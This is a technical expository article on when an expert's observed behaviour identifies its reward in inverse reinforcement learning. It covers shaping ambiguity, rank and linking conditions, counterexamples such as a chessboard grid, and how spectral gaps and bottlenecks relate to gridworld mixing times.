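# Spectral gaps, bottlenecks and poorly determined rewards in inverse reinforcement learning

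## What does observed behaviour determine about a reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, which is a number for each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the inverse problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal behaviour reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost, and to economists of the 1970s who wanted to recover utility from choices. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its present form in 2000. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists uses that include studying animal behaviour, training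 machines on tasks whose reward is hard to write by hand, and trying to find out what a person really wants.

Someone who only needs to copy a demonstrator can fit its actions directly, without inferring a reward. This is called behavioural cloning. The reward is worth inferring mainly because it might still apply when the environment changes. For example, a gridworld (a toy environment of square cells) might have two rooms, each five cells by five, separated by a thin wall with one door. An agent can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to move into a wall. The true reward is 1 for every step the agent spends in the far corner of the right-hand room, and 0 everywhere else. An observer repeatedly watches a skilled agent walk from the left-hand room through the door to that corner, and infers a reward. Someone then moves the door further along the wall. Can the observer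 train a new agent on the inferred reward and expect it to reach the corner?

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask the same question about driving, namely whether a reward learned from one car in one city can be used to train another car in another city. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment similar to the moved-door example. Their agent had to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right during testing. Rewards that could depend on the agent's actions led it to take the old path, which was now blocked.

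### The demonstrator as a decision-maker

The standard model of such a setting is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set S of states (here the 50 cells), a finite set A of actions (the four moves), a transition law T, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition law T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

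The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) over all future steps t, so a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. The agent looks about 100 steps ahead when γ = 0.99 and about ten when γ = 0.9. The value function V(s) is the expected total discounted reward the agent collects from state s onward.

An agent that simply maximises this total reveals little about its reward. It always takes its best action in each state, so an observer learns which action ranks first. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) points out that the observer learns nothing about how far behind the other actions are. A constant reward fits this behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. A reward of 1 for whatever the agent did and 0 for anything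 else also fits.

Most of the theory therefore assumes a soft-optimal expert, a demonstrator who maximises discounted reward plus an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly the demonstrator spreads probability over the actions, and a number λ > 0 sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then has an explicit form:

π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ ), with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] and V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a) / λ ).

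Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and behaving soft-optimally afterwards, E[V(s′)] is the average of V over the next state, and V now includes the entropy bonuses. Every action has positive probability. A large λ makes the action probabilities more equal, and as λ shrinks to zero the policy approaches the ordinary maximiser. Since λ log( π(a | s) / π(b | s) ) equals Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), an observer can tell from the relative frequency of two actions how much better one is than the other.

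This model describes people only roughly. For example, they seem to discount hyperbolically instead of exponentially, and Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of such errors. The problem discussed here is a separate one, and it remains even when the model holds exactly and the record of behaviour is endless.

### One reward for every value function

Suppose the observer knows the transition law, γ, λ and the policy. (In a long enough record, counting how often each action occurs in each state recovers the policy.) Taking logarithms in the formula for π and rearranging gives

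r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

The observer knows everything on the right except V, and behaviour contains no information about V. This is the content of the central theorem of Cao and colleagues. Choose any function v of the state whatsoever. Then there is exactly one reward,

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

under which the observed policy is soft-optimal and has value function v.

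Under this reward, r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] equals λ log π(a | s) + v(s). Substituting this into the formula for V returns v(s), because the action probabilities sum to one, so v satisfies the equation that a value function must satisfy. The equation has no other solution. If V also satisfies it, then at the state where the gap V − v is largest, the gap is at most γ times the largest gap among the states that can follow. Since γ < 1, the largest gap cannot be positive. The same argument at the state with the smallest gap shows that the smallest gap cannot be negative, so V = v.

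Counting unknowns explains the result. The reward is a table of |S||A| numbers, or 200 in the two rooms. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy has only |S|(|A| − 1) = 150 independent numbers. The remaining |S| = 50 free numbers are the values v(s), one for each cell.

Setting v = 0 leaves the reward λ log π(a | s), which is high for whatever the demonstrator usually did. If a new agent maximises this reward plus the same entropy bonus, its total is −λ times the discounted mismatch (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between its own action probabilities and the demonstrator's. The highest possible total is zero, which the agent reaches in any environment by copying the demonstrator's action probabilities in every cell. So if the demonstrator, standing beside the door, stepped through it 97% of the time, the new agent will push against the bricked-up doorway 97% of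 the time. Although this reward fits the observed behaviour perfectly, recovering it achieves only behavioural cloning. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods make a similar choice by tacitly assuming a constant value function, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator never thinks ahead.

Now subtract one fitting reward from another. If their value functions are v and w, and f = v − w, the difference is

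f(s) − γ E[f(s′)].

Adding a term of this form to a reward is called potential shaping. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described it in 1999, and programmers use it to speed up learning. It doesn't change the optimal policy because the terms cancel along any path. On average, the agent receives f(s₀) − γf(s₁) at the first step, γf(s₁) − γ²f(s₂) at the second, and so on, and these terms sum to f(s₀), which the agent's actions can't affect. The new part of the 2021 theorem is the converse, that shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity when the expert is soft-optimal and acts in a single known environment.

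This depends on every action having positive probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with one state and two actions whose rewards are 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus, the agent takes the actions with probabilities 0.12 and 0.88. If a squared penalty on the probabilities replaces the bonus, the agent never takes the worse action, and that action's reward could be any number below 0 without changing the behaviour. Later work takes the ambiguity as its starting point. For instance, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper, uses least squares to pick one of the rewards that fit the behaviour and bounds the error in estimating it.

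### Up to shaping, or up to a constant

Behaviour identifies a reward up to shaping when every reward that fits the behaviour differs from the true one by a term of the form f(s) − γ E[f(s′)]. It identifies the reward up to a constant when every fitting reward differs from the true one by a constant that is the same for every state and action. Adding a constant c is a special case of shaping, with f equal to c/(1 − γ) in every state. In the two-room example, identification up to shaping leaves a 50-dimensional set of candidate rewards, and identification up to a constant leaves a one-dimensional set.

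In the original environment the distinction makes no difference, since all the candidates produce the same policy. It matters once the transition law changes, because the expectation in the shaping term was an average under the old law. Let f be 0 in the left-hand room and −10 in the right-hand room, with γ = 0.99 and moves that always succeed. The shaping term is then:

| Move in the original environment | Added reward |
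|---|---|
| any move that stays in the left-hand room | 0 |
| through the door, left to right | +9.9 |
| any move that stays in the right-hand room | −0.1 |
| through the door, right to left | −10 |

While the door is in place, these amounts balance exactly. An agent that goes through collects 9.9 and then loses 0.1 at every later step, which is a discounted loss of 9.9. If the door is bricked up, the action "right" in the cell beside it still earns the bonus of 9.9 but leaves the agent where it is, so the agent can collect the bonus again at every step. Pushing at the wall for ever is worth 990, while sitting in the goal corner is worth at most 90, since each step there brings 1 − 0.1. Unless λ is very large, the agent stays at the wall, and its score by the true reward is close to zero.

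Some changes do no such damage. Suppose the builder leaves the door alone but makes the floor slippery or moves the furniture inside the rooms. This f is constant within each room, so these changes don't alter its expected value after any move, and the shaping term is still a shaping term. An error of this kind stays hidden until something alters the passage between the rooms.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the rewards consistent with an expert's behaviour all lead to the same policies throughout a neighbourhood of the original transition law, however small, only if those rewards differ from the true one by constants. The proof shows that any such neighbourhood contains two transition laws such that any other difference between rewards changes the policies under at least one of them. The theorem requires exactly equal policies, which is stricter than necessary in practice. In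 their 2024 paper, they call a reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if the policy it produces is within ε of optimal in each of them, measured by the true reward. A reward can meet this condition even if it doesn't produce exactly the same policies as the true reward.

Letting the reward depend on the next state, instead of writing it as r(s, a), partly solves the problem. The term f(s) − γf(s′), evaluated at the state where the agent lands, is then harmless in every environment. But such rewards bring another ambiguity, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls S′-redistribution. An observer can shift reward among the possible next states without changing the average, and can give impossible transitions any reward. The observed behaviour therefore doesn't determine the reward for stepping through the wall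 where the new door now stands, because that transition was impossible while the observer was watching.

There are two usual ways to narrow the ambiguity from shaping to a constant. One is to assume a state-only reward, which depends on the current state and not on the action taken. This rules out the example above, because a state-only reward cannot give 9.9 to one move out of a cell and nothing to the others. The assumption is enough only under certain conditions on the transition law, however. The other way is to watch the same demonstrator in a second environment. If the door were somewhere else, the demonstrator would walk past its old location, which would show that the bonus there was spurious. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), as few as two environments can resolve the ambiguity if they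 are sufficiently different.

### The matrix P and the hypothesis

The ambiguity discussed so far is exact, meaning that two rewards produce identical behaviour. With finite data, rewards can also be hard to distinguish when they produce slightly different behaviour. Villin and colleagues measure this weaker ambiguity by the curvature of the loss that an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm minimises, which describes how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves in a given direction. No number of demonstrations can determine the reward in a direction with zero curvature, but enough of them can if the curvature is small and positive. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved for rewards that are linear in known features that the squared error, weighted by curvature, shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. A direction with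 a hundredth of the curvature therefore needs about a hundred times as many demonstrations for the same accuracy. A change in the reward is nearly unidentified if it is large but alters the observed behaviour too little to detect with a realistic amount of data.

Is there a property of the environment that warns of this in advance? One candidate is a matrix. Let P be the state-to-state transition matrix that results from averaging the transition law over the expert's policy:

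P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a).

If two state-only rewards both fit the behaviour and differ by b(s), then b(s) = f(s) − γ E[f(s′)] for every action, where f is some function of the state. Averaging over the expert's actions gives b = (I − γP) f, where I is the identity matrix and P is the state transition matrix under the expert's policy. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) let γ approach 1 and base a criterion for transfer on the matrix P − I. They argue that behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant if the only functions this matrix sends to zero are the constants. They then use singular values to study how close a large environment comes to failing this condition.

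A matrix turns the unit sphere into an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the sphere. If a singular value is zero, the matrix flattens some direction completely, so the output does not determine the input. If the smallest singular value is positive but near zero, the input can be recovered, but small errors in the output can become large errors in the result. The smallest singular value of I − P, which has the same singular values as P − I, is always zero because each row of P sums to one, so I − P maps constant functions to zero. The informative number is therefore the second smallest, called the singular-value gap. It is computed with each state weighted by the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time the chain spends there.

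If each of the two rooms is a single state and the agent changes rooms with probability 0.01 at each step, then I − P sends the constant function (1, 1) to (0, 0) and sends (1, −1) to (0.02, −0.02). The spectral gap is therefore 0.02. A room function is one that is constant inside each room and differs between rooms. Both (1, −1) and the f that made transfer fail above are room functions.

Cao and colleagues had already remarked that the stability of their two-environment result depends on how the largest singular value of a related system of equations compares with the second smallest. Put beside the criterion of Zhang and colleagues, the remark suggests a hypothesis about environments that mix slowly, meaning that the agent's position depends for a long time on where it started, as in large grids or rooms with narrow doors:

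1. A bottleneck makes P − I nearly singular. When the agent seldom changes rooms, the matrix shrinks room functions almost to nothing.
2. Near-singularity leaves the reward nearly unidentified. This does not follow from the algebra alone, because a matrix that shrinks f also shrinks b, the change in the reward that f produces.
3. A nearly unidentified reward transfers badly. Errors that the demonstrations could not reveal become costly when the environment changes, as they did when the door moved.

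## When is a state-only reward determined?

If the true reward and the inferred reward both depend only on the state, the shaping term f(s) − γ E[f(s′)] that separates them must be the same for every action, and few functions f satisfy this. Two papers give conditions under which only constant functions do. Cao and colleagues compare the actions available in each state, while Zhang and colleagues use the matrix P − I, which averages over those actions. In some simple environments one condition holds and the other fails, and the hypothesis about bottlenecks depends on the matrix.

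### Comparing actions

The relative frequency of two actions a and b in the same state gives the difference between their Q-values. With a state-only reward, r(s) cancels from this difference:

λ log( π(a | s) / π(b | s) ) = γ ( E[V(s′) | s, a] − E[V(s′) | s, b] ).

This leaves only how much better the next state is, on average, after one action than after the other. In the two-room example, each of the 50 cells gives three independent comparisons, so there are 150 equations for 50 unknown values. Such a system may have no solution. Cao and colleagues prove that if it has none, no state-only reward explains the behaviour, so an observer can test the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. When there is no solution, they suggest using the least-squares solution, which in a sense makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible.

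Suppose V is a solution. Then V + f is also a solution exactly when, in every state, the expected value of f at the next state is the same under every action. Behaviour therefore identifies a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if no non-constant f has this property (their Corollary 3).

The proof also needs the fact that a non-constant f always changes the reward by a non-constant amount b(s) = f(s) − γ E[f(s′)]. At the state where f is largest, the expected next value of f can't exceed f itself, so b is at least (1 − γ) max f there. By the same reasoning, b is at most (1 − γ) min f at the state where f is smallest, so b takes at least two values. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an equivalent condition and credits the underlying shaping result partly to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who proved it for what economists call dynamic discrete choice.

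In the two rooms, moves always succeed, so the expected next value of f is its value at the cell where the agent lands. The condition therefore requires f to be equal at all cells the agent can reach in one move from a given cell. From a corner, the agent can stay put by pushing against the wall or step to either neighbour, so f is the same at all three cells. Repeating the argument from cell to cell extends the equality along the walls, into the interior and through the door. So f is constant, and unlimited data would identify the reward up to a constant, however seldom the demonstrator used the door.

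### The rank condition and its proof

By Zhang and colleagues' criterion, behaviour identifies a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if rank(P − I) = |S| − 1. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows, and when it equals |S| − 1, P − I sends only constant functions to zero. Equivalently, there is only one group of states in which the expert can end up for good. The two rooms also pass this test, since the expert can get from any cell to any other.

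To prove the criterion, Zhang and colleagues let r be the true reward and r′ = r + b another state-only reward that yields the same policy. They first claim that the Q-functions of the two rewards differ by a function f of the state alone. This is true for a soft-optimal expert, because how often it takes each action in a state determines the differences between the actions' Q-values. But they justify the claim for an expert who always takes the single best action, and for that expert it is false, because the choices show only which action has the highest Q-value.

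The claim leads to the equation b(s) = f(s) − γ E[f(s′)] for every action. (Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign for f.) This equation is correct for a soft-optimal expert and implies Corollary 3, since b doesn't depend on the action. But the proof averages it over the expert's actions, which leaves only b = (I − γP) f. Averaging discards the comparison between actions and, in the two rooms, reduces 200 equations to 50.

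The averaged equation doesn't restrict b, because for every b there is an f that satisfies it. Such an f exists because the matrix I − γP is invertible when γ < 1. If f = γPf, then max |f| ≤ γ max |f|, so f must be zero.

In the proof, Zhang and colleagues then consider the homogeneous system (I − γP) f = 0. They observe that as γ approaches 1 the rank condition leaves only constant solutions, and they conclude that f, and hence b, is constant. But f solves (I − γP) f = b, where b is the unknown difference between the two rewards. Replacing b with zero assumes that the rewards are equal, which is stronger than the theorem's conclusion.

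The problem remains as γ tends to 1. At γ = 1 the rank condition implies that b determines f up to a constant, but b can still be any function whose long-run average is zero.

### Who chooses the next state?

Simple environments show that the criterion itself, not only its proof, fails in both directions. Suppose there are three states and, whatever the agent does, the next state is each of the three with probability 1/3. Every entry of P is then 1/3, so P − I sends constant functions to zero and negates functions whose values sum to zero. Its singular values are 0, 1 and 1, so it has rank 2, as the criterion requires, and is not close to having a lower rank.

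Yet we can't learn anything about the reward from behaviour in this environment. The agent can't influence where it goes, so it maximises the entropy bonus by taking all actions equally often. It does so under any state-only reward, including (10, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 10). For these two rewards, b = (10, 0, −10). The entries of b sum to zero, so f = b solves the averaged equation, and this f is far from constant.

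In a random environment, the probability of a demonstrator's path is not always proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and the exponential of its total reward, though this is a common assumption. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an environment of this kind, in which one state's reward is 10 higher than the rest. The formula would make paths through that state more common, but the agent cannot make them more common.

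The opposite failure occurs in an example that *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives in support of the rank condition. The example has three states A, C and B, and its matrix P has the rows (1, 0, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 0, 1). An agent that reaches A or B stays there forever. The matrix P − I has only one non-zero row, so its rank is 1 instead of 2. It sends to zero both the constants and the function with f(A) = 1, f(C) = 0 and f(B) = −1. The paper concludes that no algorithm of the type it studies can recover the reward here.

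Suppose, however, that the agent at C has three actions: "stay", "go to A" and "go to B". The expected next value of f is f(C), f(A) or f(B), depending on the action. These are equal only if f is constant, so by Corollary 3 behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant.

The recovery can be written out. Let there be three actions in A and B too, all of which leave the agent where it is. Then V(A) = ( r(A) + λ log 3 ) / (1 − γ), and similarly for B. Comparing the frequencies of the two ways of leaving C gives

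r(A) − r(B) = λ · (1 − γ)/γ · log( π(go to A) / π(go to B) ).

With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, a demonstrator who goes to A 2.46 times as often as to B must get 0.1 more reward per step there. How often the demonstrator stays at C reveals the remaining difference:

r(C) − r(A) = λ log( 3 π(stay) ) + λ · (1 − γ)/γ · log( π(stay) / π(go to A) ).

If all three probabilities are 1/3, every logarithm is zero and the three states have equal rewards. So a soft-optimal demonstrator with these actions produces the matrix in the example only if the reward is constant. An observer can therefore recover the reward from this matrix, up to a constant, although the matrix was supposed to make recovery impossible.

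The same matrix would also arise if every action at C spun the wheel, and then behaviour would reveal nothing. Likewise, a matrix with 1/3 in every entry would arise if the agent could go to any of three equally rewarding states by choice. This gives four environments with only two matrices between them:

| Matrix P | Rank condition | Agent chooses the next state | Chance chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
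| 1/3 in every entry | met | identified up to a constant | not identified |
| A and B absorbing | not met | identified up to a constant | not identified |

Each matrix P appears both with a reward that is determined and with one that is not, so no condition on P alone can be correct, including one on its rank or singular values. The answer depends on the differences between the transition matrices of individual actions, which are lost when averaging over the policy. Cao and colleagues remark that the stability of their results for state-only rewards also depends on singular values, but these are the singular values of the matrix that stacks the differences.

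### A chessboard

Part of an agent's reward can remain undetermined even when the agent chooses every move and P − I has the required rank. One example is a rectangular grid that wraps around from right to left and from top to bottom. Both sides have an even number of squares, and the squares are coloured like a chessboard. The agent can move up, down, left or right but cannot wait, so every move takes it to a square of the other colour.

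Let f be c on black squares and −c on white ones. After any move f has changed sign, so its expected next value is −f(s) under every action. The corresponding change in the reward is b(s) = f(s) + γ f(s), which means c(1 + γ) on black and −c(1 + γ) on white. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the agent gets an extra 1.99 on every black square and loses 1.99 on every white one. Starting on black, these amounts add up to

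1.99 × (1 − 0.99 + 0.99² − 0.99³ + …) = 1,

and starting on white they add up to −1. The agent can't change this total by anything it does, so its behaviour stays the same.

The agent can get from every square to every other, so rank(P − I) = |S| − 1 and the criterion wrongly implies that behaviour identifies the reward. Looking for small singular values doesn't reveal the problem either. Since P reverses the sign of f, I − P multiplies f by 2. No singular value can be larger than 2, because averaging over next states never increases the size of a function, measured with weights from the stationary distribution. The hidden direction therefore has the largest possible singular value, whereas bottlenecks produce small ones.

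The ambiguity would matter if the environment changed. If an agent were trained on the altered reward in a new grid that let it wait, it could stand on a black square and collect 1.99 at every step, for a total of 199.

### Linked states

Fu and colleagues proposed another condition, decomposability, several years before the rank condition. They call two states linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked. The argument resembles the one above for the two rooms. Since b(s) doesn't depend on the action, f must have the same value at all the states that can follow s, and the links extend this equality to the whole environment.

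This is valid when moves always succeed. When their outcomes are random, the equations only make the expected values of f equal, so f itself can still vary. The wheel of fortune links all three states but identifies nothing. Cao and colleagues observe that Fu and colleagues leave the role of actions unclear, and that on some readings their condition isn't enough.

The corrected version is Corollary 4 of Cao and colleagues. It applies if moves always succeed, or if each state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states. Under either assumption, behaviour identifies a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. To see why the number of actions matters, suppose that m states can follow s and that m independent actions all give f the same expected value k. Then f − k averages to zero under m independent distributions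 over m states, which is possible only if it is zero at each of them. The wheel doesn't meet this condition because it has three possible next states but only one distribution.

Fu and colleagues suggest that adding a transition from every state to itself makes an environment decomposable, but the agent has to be able to choose whether to take that transition. A "wait" action solves the problem on the chessboard, because from a black square the agent can then choose between staying on black and moving to white. If instead every move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the agent where it is, all the squares are linked and the colours no longer alternate strictly. Yet the expected next value of f is −0.9 f(s) + 0.1 f(s) = −0.8 f(s) under every action, so the demonstrator's behaviour still doesn't reveal the chessboard reward, which is now ±c(1 + 0.8γ). Corollary 4 doesn't apply here because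 there are five possible next squares and only four actions.

Links can also be missing in environments unlike a chessboard. Suppose the top of a slide always leads to its foot, and the slide is the only way to reach the foot. An agent that values the foot at 1 behaves like one that values the top at γ, because reaching the top guarantees a reward of 1 one step later, which is worth γ at the top. Cao and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which the agent is in one set of states now if and only if it will be in another set at the next step. Reward can then move between the two sets, with a factor of γ for the delay, without affecting any decision.

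Kim and colleagues derive a related condition under different assumptions. Their demonstrator acts for a fixed number of steps in an environment where moves always succeed, and the reward may depend on the action. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the probability of a path from a given starting state is then proportional to the exponential of its total discounted reward. So the observer learns the total for every path, up to a constant, and has to work out the rewards of the individual steps. Kim and colleagues prove that, when the agent can get from every state-action pair to every other and the horizon is long enough, the observer can do this if and only if the environment is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every closed route. On the even chessboard every closed route has an even length, so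 the condition fails. A single state where the agent can stay put is enough to satisfy it, so Kim and colleagues advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values to build a maze in which the mouse can remain still.

If the agent can get from every state to every other, aperiodicity is necessary to determine a state-only reward over an infinite horizon too, but it isn't sufficient. For example, a playground with a slide and a bench to wait on is aperiodic, but the observer can't tell whether the reward is at the top of the slide or at its foot. The observer can tell if there is a deadline, because an agent that arrives at the top on its last step gets any reward there but never reaches the foot. Its choices just before the deadline therefore show which of the two it wants.

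*Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) tested numerically whether behaviour identifies the reward on a five-by-five grid with a horizon of 15 steps. Each action succeeded with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moved to a random neighbour or stayed in place. Behaviour identified the reward up to a constant from any starting cell, but no longer did so when transitions from a cell to itself were removed. This agrees with the chessboard argument, since every remaining transition connects cells of different colours.

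### Bumping into walls

Most gridworlds have walls and don't wrap around. In the 100-cell grid of *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, an action that would take the agent off the grid leaves it where it is. The agent can therefore wait by bumping into a wall. If moves always succeed, this is enough to identify a state-only reward up to a constant, by Corollary 4. But bumps are the only moves that keep the agent on the same colour, so all the evidence about the chessboard direction comes from them.

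In a walled grid, the chessboard reward adds c(1 + γ) to every black cell and subtracts it from every white one. This has the same effect on behaviour as rewarding the agent 2γc for each bump into a wall on black and penalising it 2γc for each bump on white. A step that changes colour earns f(s) − γf(s′), where f is c on black cells and −c on white ones, just as on the wrap-around grid, and these terms cancel along the path. A bump leaves the agent in the same cell, so it earns 2γc more than this formula gives on black and 2γc less on white.

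Suppose γ = 0.99 and the chessboard reward is plus or minus 0.1λ. The effective reward per bump is then about 0.1λ in size. If bumps are rare, this makes them roughly 10% more frequent on black cells and 10% less frequent on white ones. An observer who would otherwise expect equal numbers on the two colours needs about 400 bumps before the difference reaches two standard deviations. If the demonstrator bumps into a wall once in a thousand steps, that takes about 400,000 steps. The number of steps needed is inversely proportional to the bump rate, so the chessboard direction is nearly unidentified for a demonstrator who almost never touches the walls.

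An agent moving at random would bump into a wall once in ten steps on a 10 × 10 grid and once in a hundred on a 100 × 100 grid, because the share of cells along the edge shrinks as the grid grows. A skilled demonstrator usually bumps less, since a bump wastes a step, but the main exception is when the goal is beside a wall. In the two-room example, the goal is in a corner and the agent stays there by pushing against the wall, so bumps are common and the chessboard direction is much easier to detect. If the goal were in the middle of the room, the agent could only step off it and back on.

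This problem doesn't depend on bottlenecks. It arises even in a single open room, and adding a "wait" action would help, whereas widening a door wouldn't. Larger grids mix more slowly and also give the demonstrator fewer walls to bump into, so if rewards inferred in larger grids were less accurate, slow mixing might not be the cause.

### What P − I measures

Although P − I doesn't determine whether behaviour identifies a reward, it does describe how rewards turn into long-run values. For γ < 1, the equation b = (I − γP) f has the solution

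f = b + γPb + γ²P²b + …

The term γᵗPᵗb is the discounted amount of b that the expert expects to collect t steps from now. So f is the expected discounted total of b collected under the expert's policy from each starting state. The matrix I − γP converts values into rewards, and its inverse does the reverse. As γ approaches 1, I − P plays the same role for differences in value between states.

If I − P has a small singular value, it maps some function f to a much smaller function b, so a small change b in the reward produces a large change in value. In the earlier example of two one-state rooms, the agent moves between rooms with probability 0.01 at each step. Suppose b is 0.1 in the left-hand room and −0.1 in the right-hand one. With γ = 0.99, the value changes by about +3.4 on the left and −3.4 on the right, more than 30 times the change in reward, because the agent usually stays in one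 room for a long time and receives the same change at every step. On the even chessboard, a reward change of plus or minus 0.1 changes the value by only about 0.05, because gains and losses alternate. On the wheel of fortune, adding a reward that sums to zero over the states changes each state's value by exactly the amount added there, because the next state doesn't depend on the current one.

The demonstrator's choices depend on the rewards only through these values. At a door, the demonstrator chooses between next states in different rooms, so a small difference in reward between the rooms can greatly affect its choice. In this respect, a small singular value makes the difference easier to detect. But if the demonstrator rarely reaches the door, there are few such choices to observe.

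## What makes P − I nearly singular?

The first step of the hypothesis is a statement about random walks. Mathematicians studied it because they wanted to know how long a simulation that moves randomly among many states must run before it has crossed every bottleneck often enough to give reliable averages. By the late 1980s they had an answer for reversible walks, which look the same forwards and backwards in time. *Spectral Gap of Nonreversible Markov Chains* (Chatterjee, 2023) gave one for every finite Markov chain in which each state has positive long-run probability.

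### Gap, bottleneck and mixing time

Let μ(s) be the stationary probability of state s, and let ‖f‖ be the root-mean-square of a function f, weighting each state s by μ(s).

The singular-value gap ("the gap") is the smallest value of ‖(I − P)f‖ / ‖f‖ among non-zero functions f whose average under μ is zero. The zero-average condition excludes constant functions.

In the long run, some fraction of the steps that start in a given set of states end outside it. The bottleneck ratio, also called conductance or the Cheeger constant, is the smallest such fraction over all sets with at most half the stationary probability.

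The mixing time is the number of steps after which the starting state hardly matters. More exactly, it is the number of steps needed, from any starting state, for the probability of finding the expert in any set of states to be within 1/4 of that set's stationary probability.

In the earlier example of two one-state rooms, if the expert changes rooms with probability ε at each step, the gap is 2ε. Each room has stationary probability 1/2, so the bottleneck ratio is ε. After n steps, the expert is in its starting room with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ/2. With ε = 0.01, this probability comes within 1/4 of 1/2 after 35 steps.

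### Why a room function almost vanishes

At each state s, (I − P)f equals f(s) minus the expected value of f one step later. If f is a room function, this difference is zero wherever the expert can't leave the room in one step, so it can be nonzero only at cells beside a door.

Suppose two rooms of 10 × 10 cells are joined by one door, and a walker chooses among the four moves at random, staying where it is when it hits a wall. Let f be 1 in the left room and −1 in the right room. The walker steps through the door with probability 1/4 from either of the two cells beside it, so (I − P)f is 1/2 at the left one, −1/2 at the right one, and zero at the other 198 cells. The root-mean-square size of (I − P)f is 0.05, compared with 1 for f.

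The gap is much smaller still. It is possible to show this with a formula for reversible chains, those in which the walker goes from s to s′ as often as from s′ to s in the long run. For these chains, the gap is the smallest value, over functions that average to zero, of

average of ½ (f(now) − f(next))² ÷ average of f².

With the room function above, a step contributes ½ × 2² = 2 if it passes through the door and 0 otherwise. The walker is in one of the two door cells 1% of the time and crosses on a quarter of those steps, so the average contribution is 0.005 and the gap is at most 0.005.

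The same calculation works for any set of states in any reversible chain, and shows that the gap is at most twice the bottleneck ratio. There is also a bound in the other direction. Levin and Peres, in *Markov Chains and Mixing Times*, credit the full inequality to Sinclair and Jerrum and to Lawler and Sokal:

ratio²/2 ≤ gap ≤ 2 × ratio.

So a narrow bottleneck forces the gap to be small, and a small gap implies a bottleneck somewhere. But the two bounds are far apart when the ratio is small. The two-state chain is at the upper end, since its gap is exactly twice its ratio. A random walker on a ring of 2n cells, who stays put half the time, is near the lower end. Half the ring has only two exits, so the ratio is 1/(2n). The gap is about π²/(4n²), roughly 20 times the lower bound of 1/(8n²) however long the ring is.

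### Large grids without doors

An open grid behaves like the ring. The random walker on an n × n grid moves horizontally in half of its steps and vertically in the other half. Its column alone performs a random walk on a row of n cells, and Levin and Peres calculate that such a walk has a gap of 1 − cos(π/n). Since the column gets a chance to change only every other step on average, the gap for the grid is half of this:

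gap = (1 − cos(π/n)) / 2.

For large n this is about 2.5 divided by the number of cells. The bottleneck ratio is 1/(2n), from cutting the grid in half along a straight line. For reversible chains the mixing time is also at least 0.69 × (1/gap − 1), which gives the last column here:

| Grid | Bottleneck ratio | Gap | Mixing time, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.05 | 0.024 | 28 |
| 30 × 30 | 0.017 | 0.0027 | 253 |
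| 100 × 100 | 0.005 | 0.00025 | 2,809 |

In an open grid, the function that I − P shrinks most is a cosine that falls from one wall to the opposite one, rather than a room function. A single step hardly changes the cosine's value anywhere, so the gap can be smaller than a door would make it. Two one-state rooms with a bottleneck ratio of 0.005 have a gap of 0.01, 40 times that of the 100 × 100 grid with the same ratio.

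The length of the grid's longest side determines the gap. A single row of 100 cells has the same gap, 0.00025, as the 100 × 100 grid, which has a hundred times as many cells. So the number of states is a poor guide to how nearly singular P − I is.

### What a door costs

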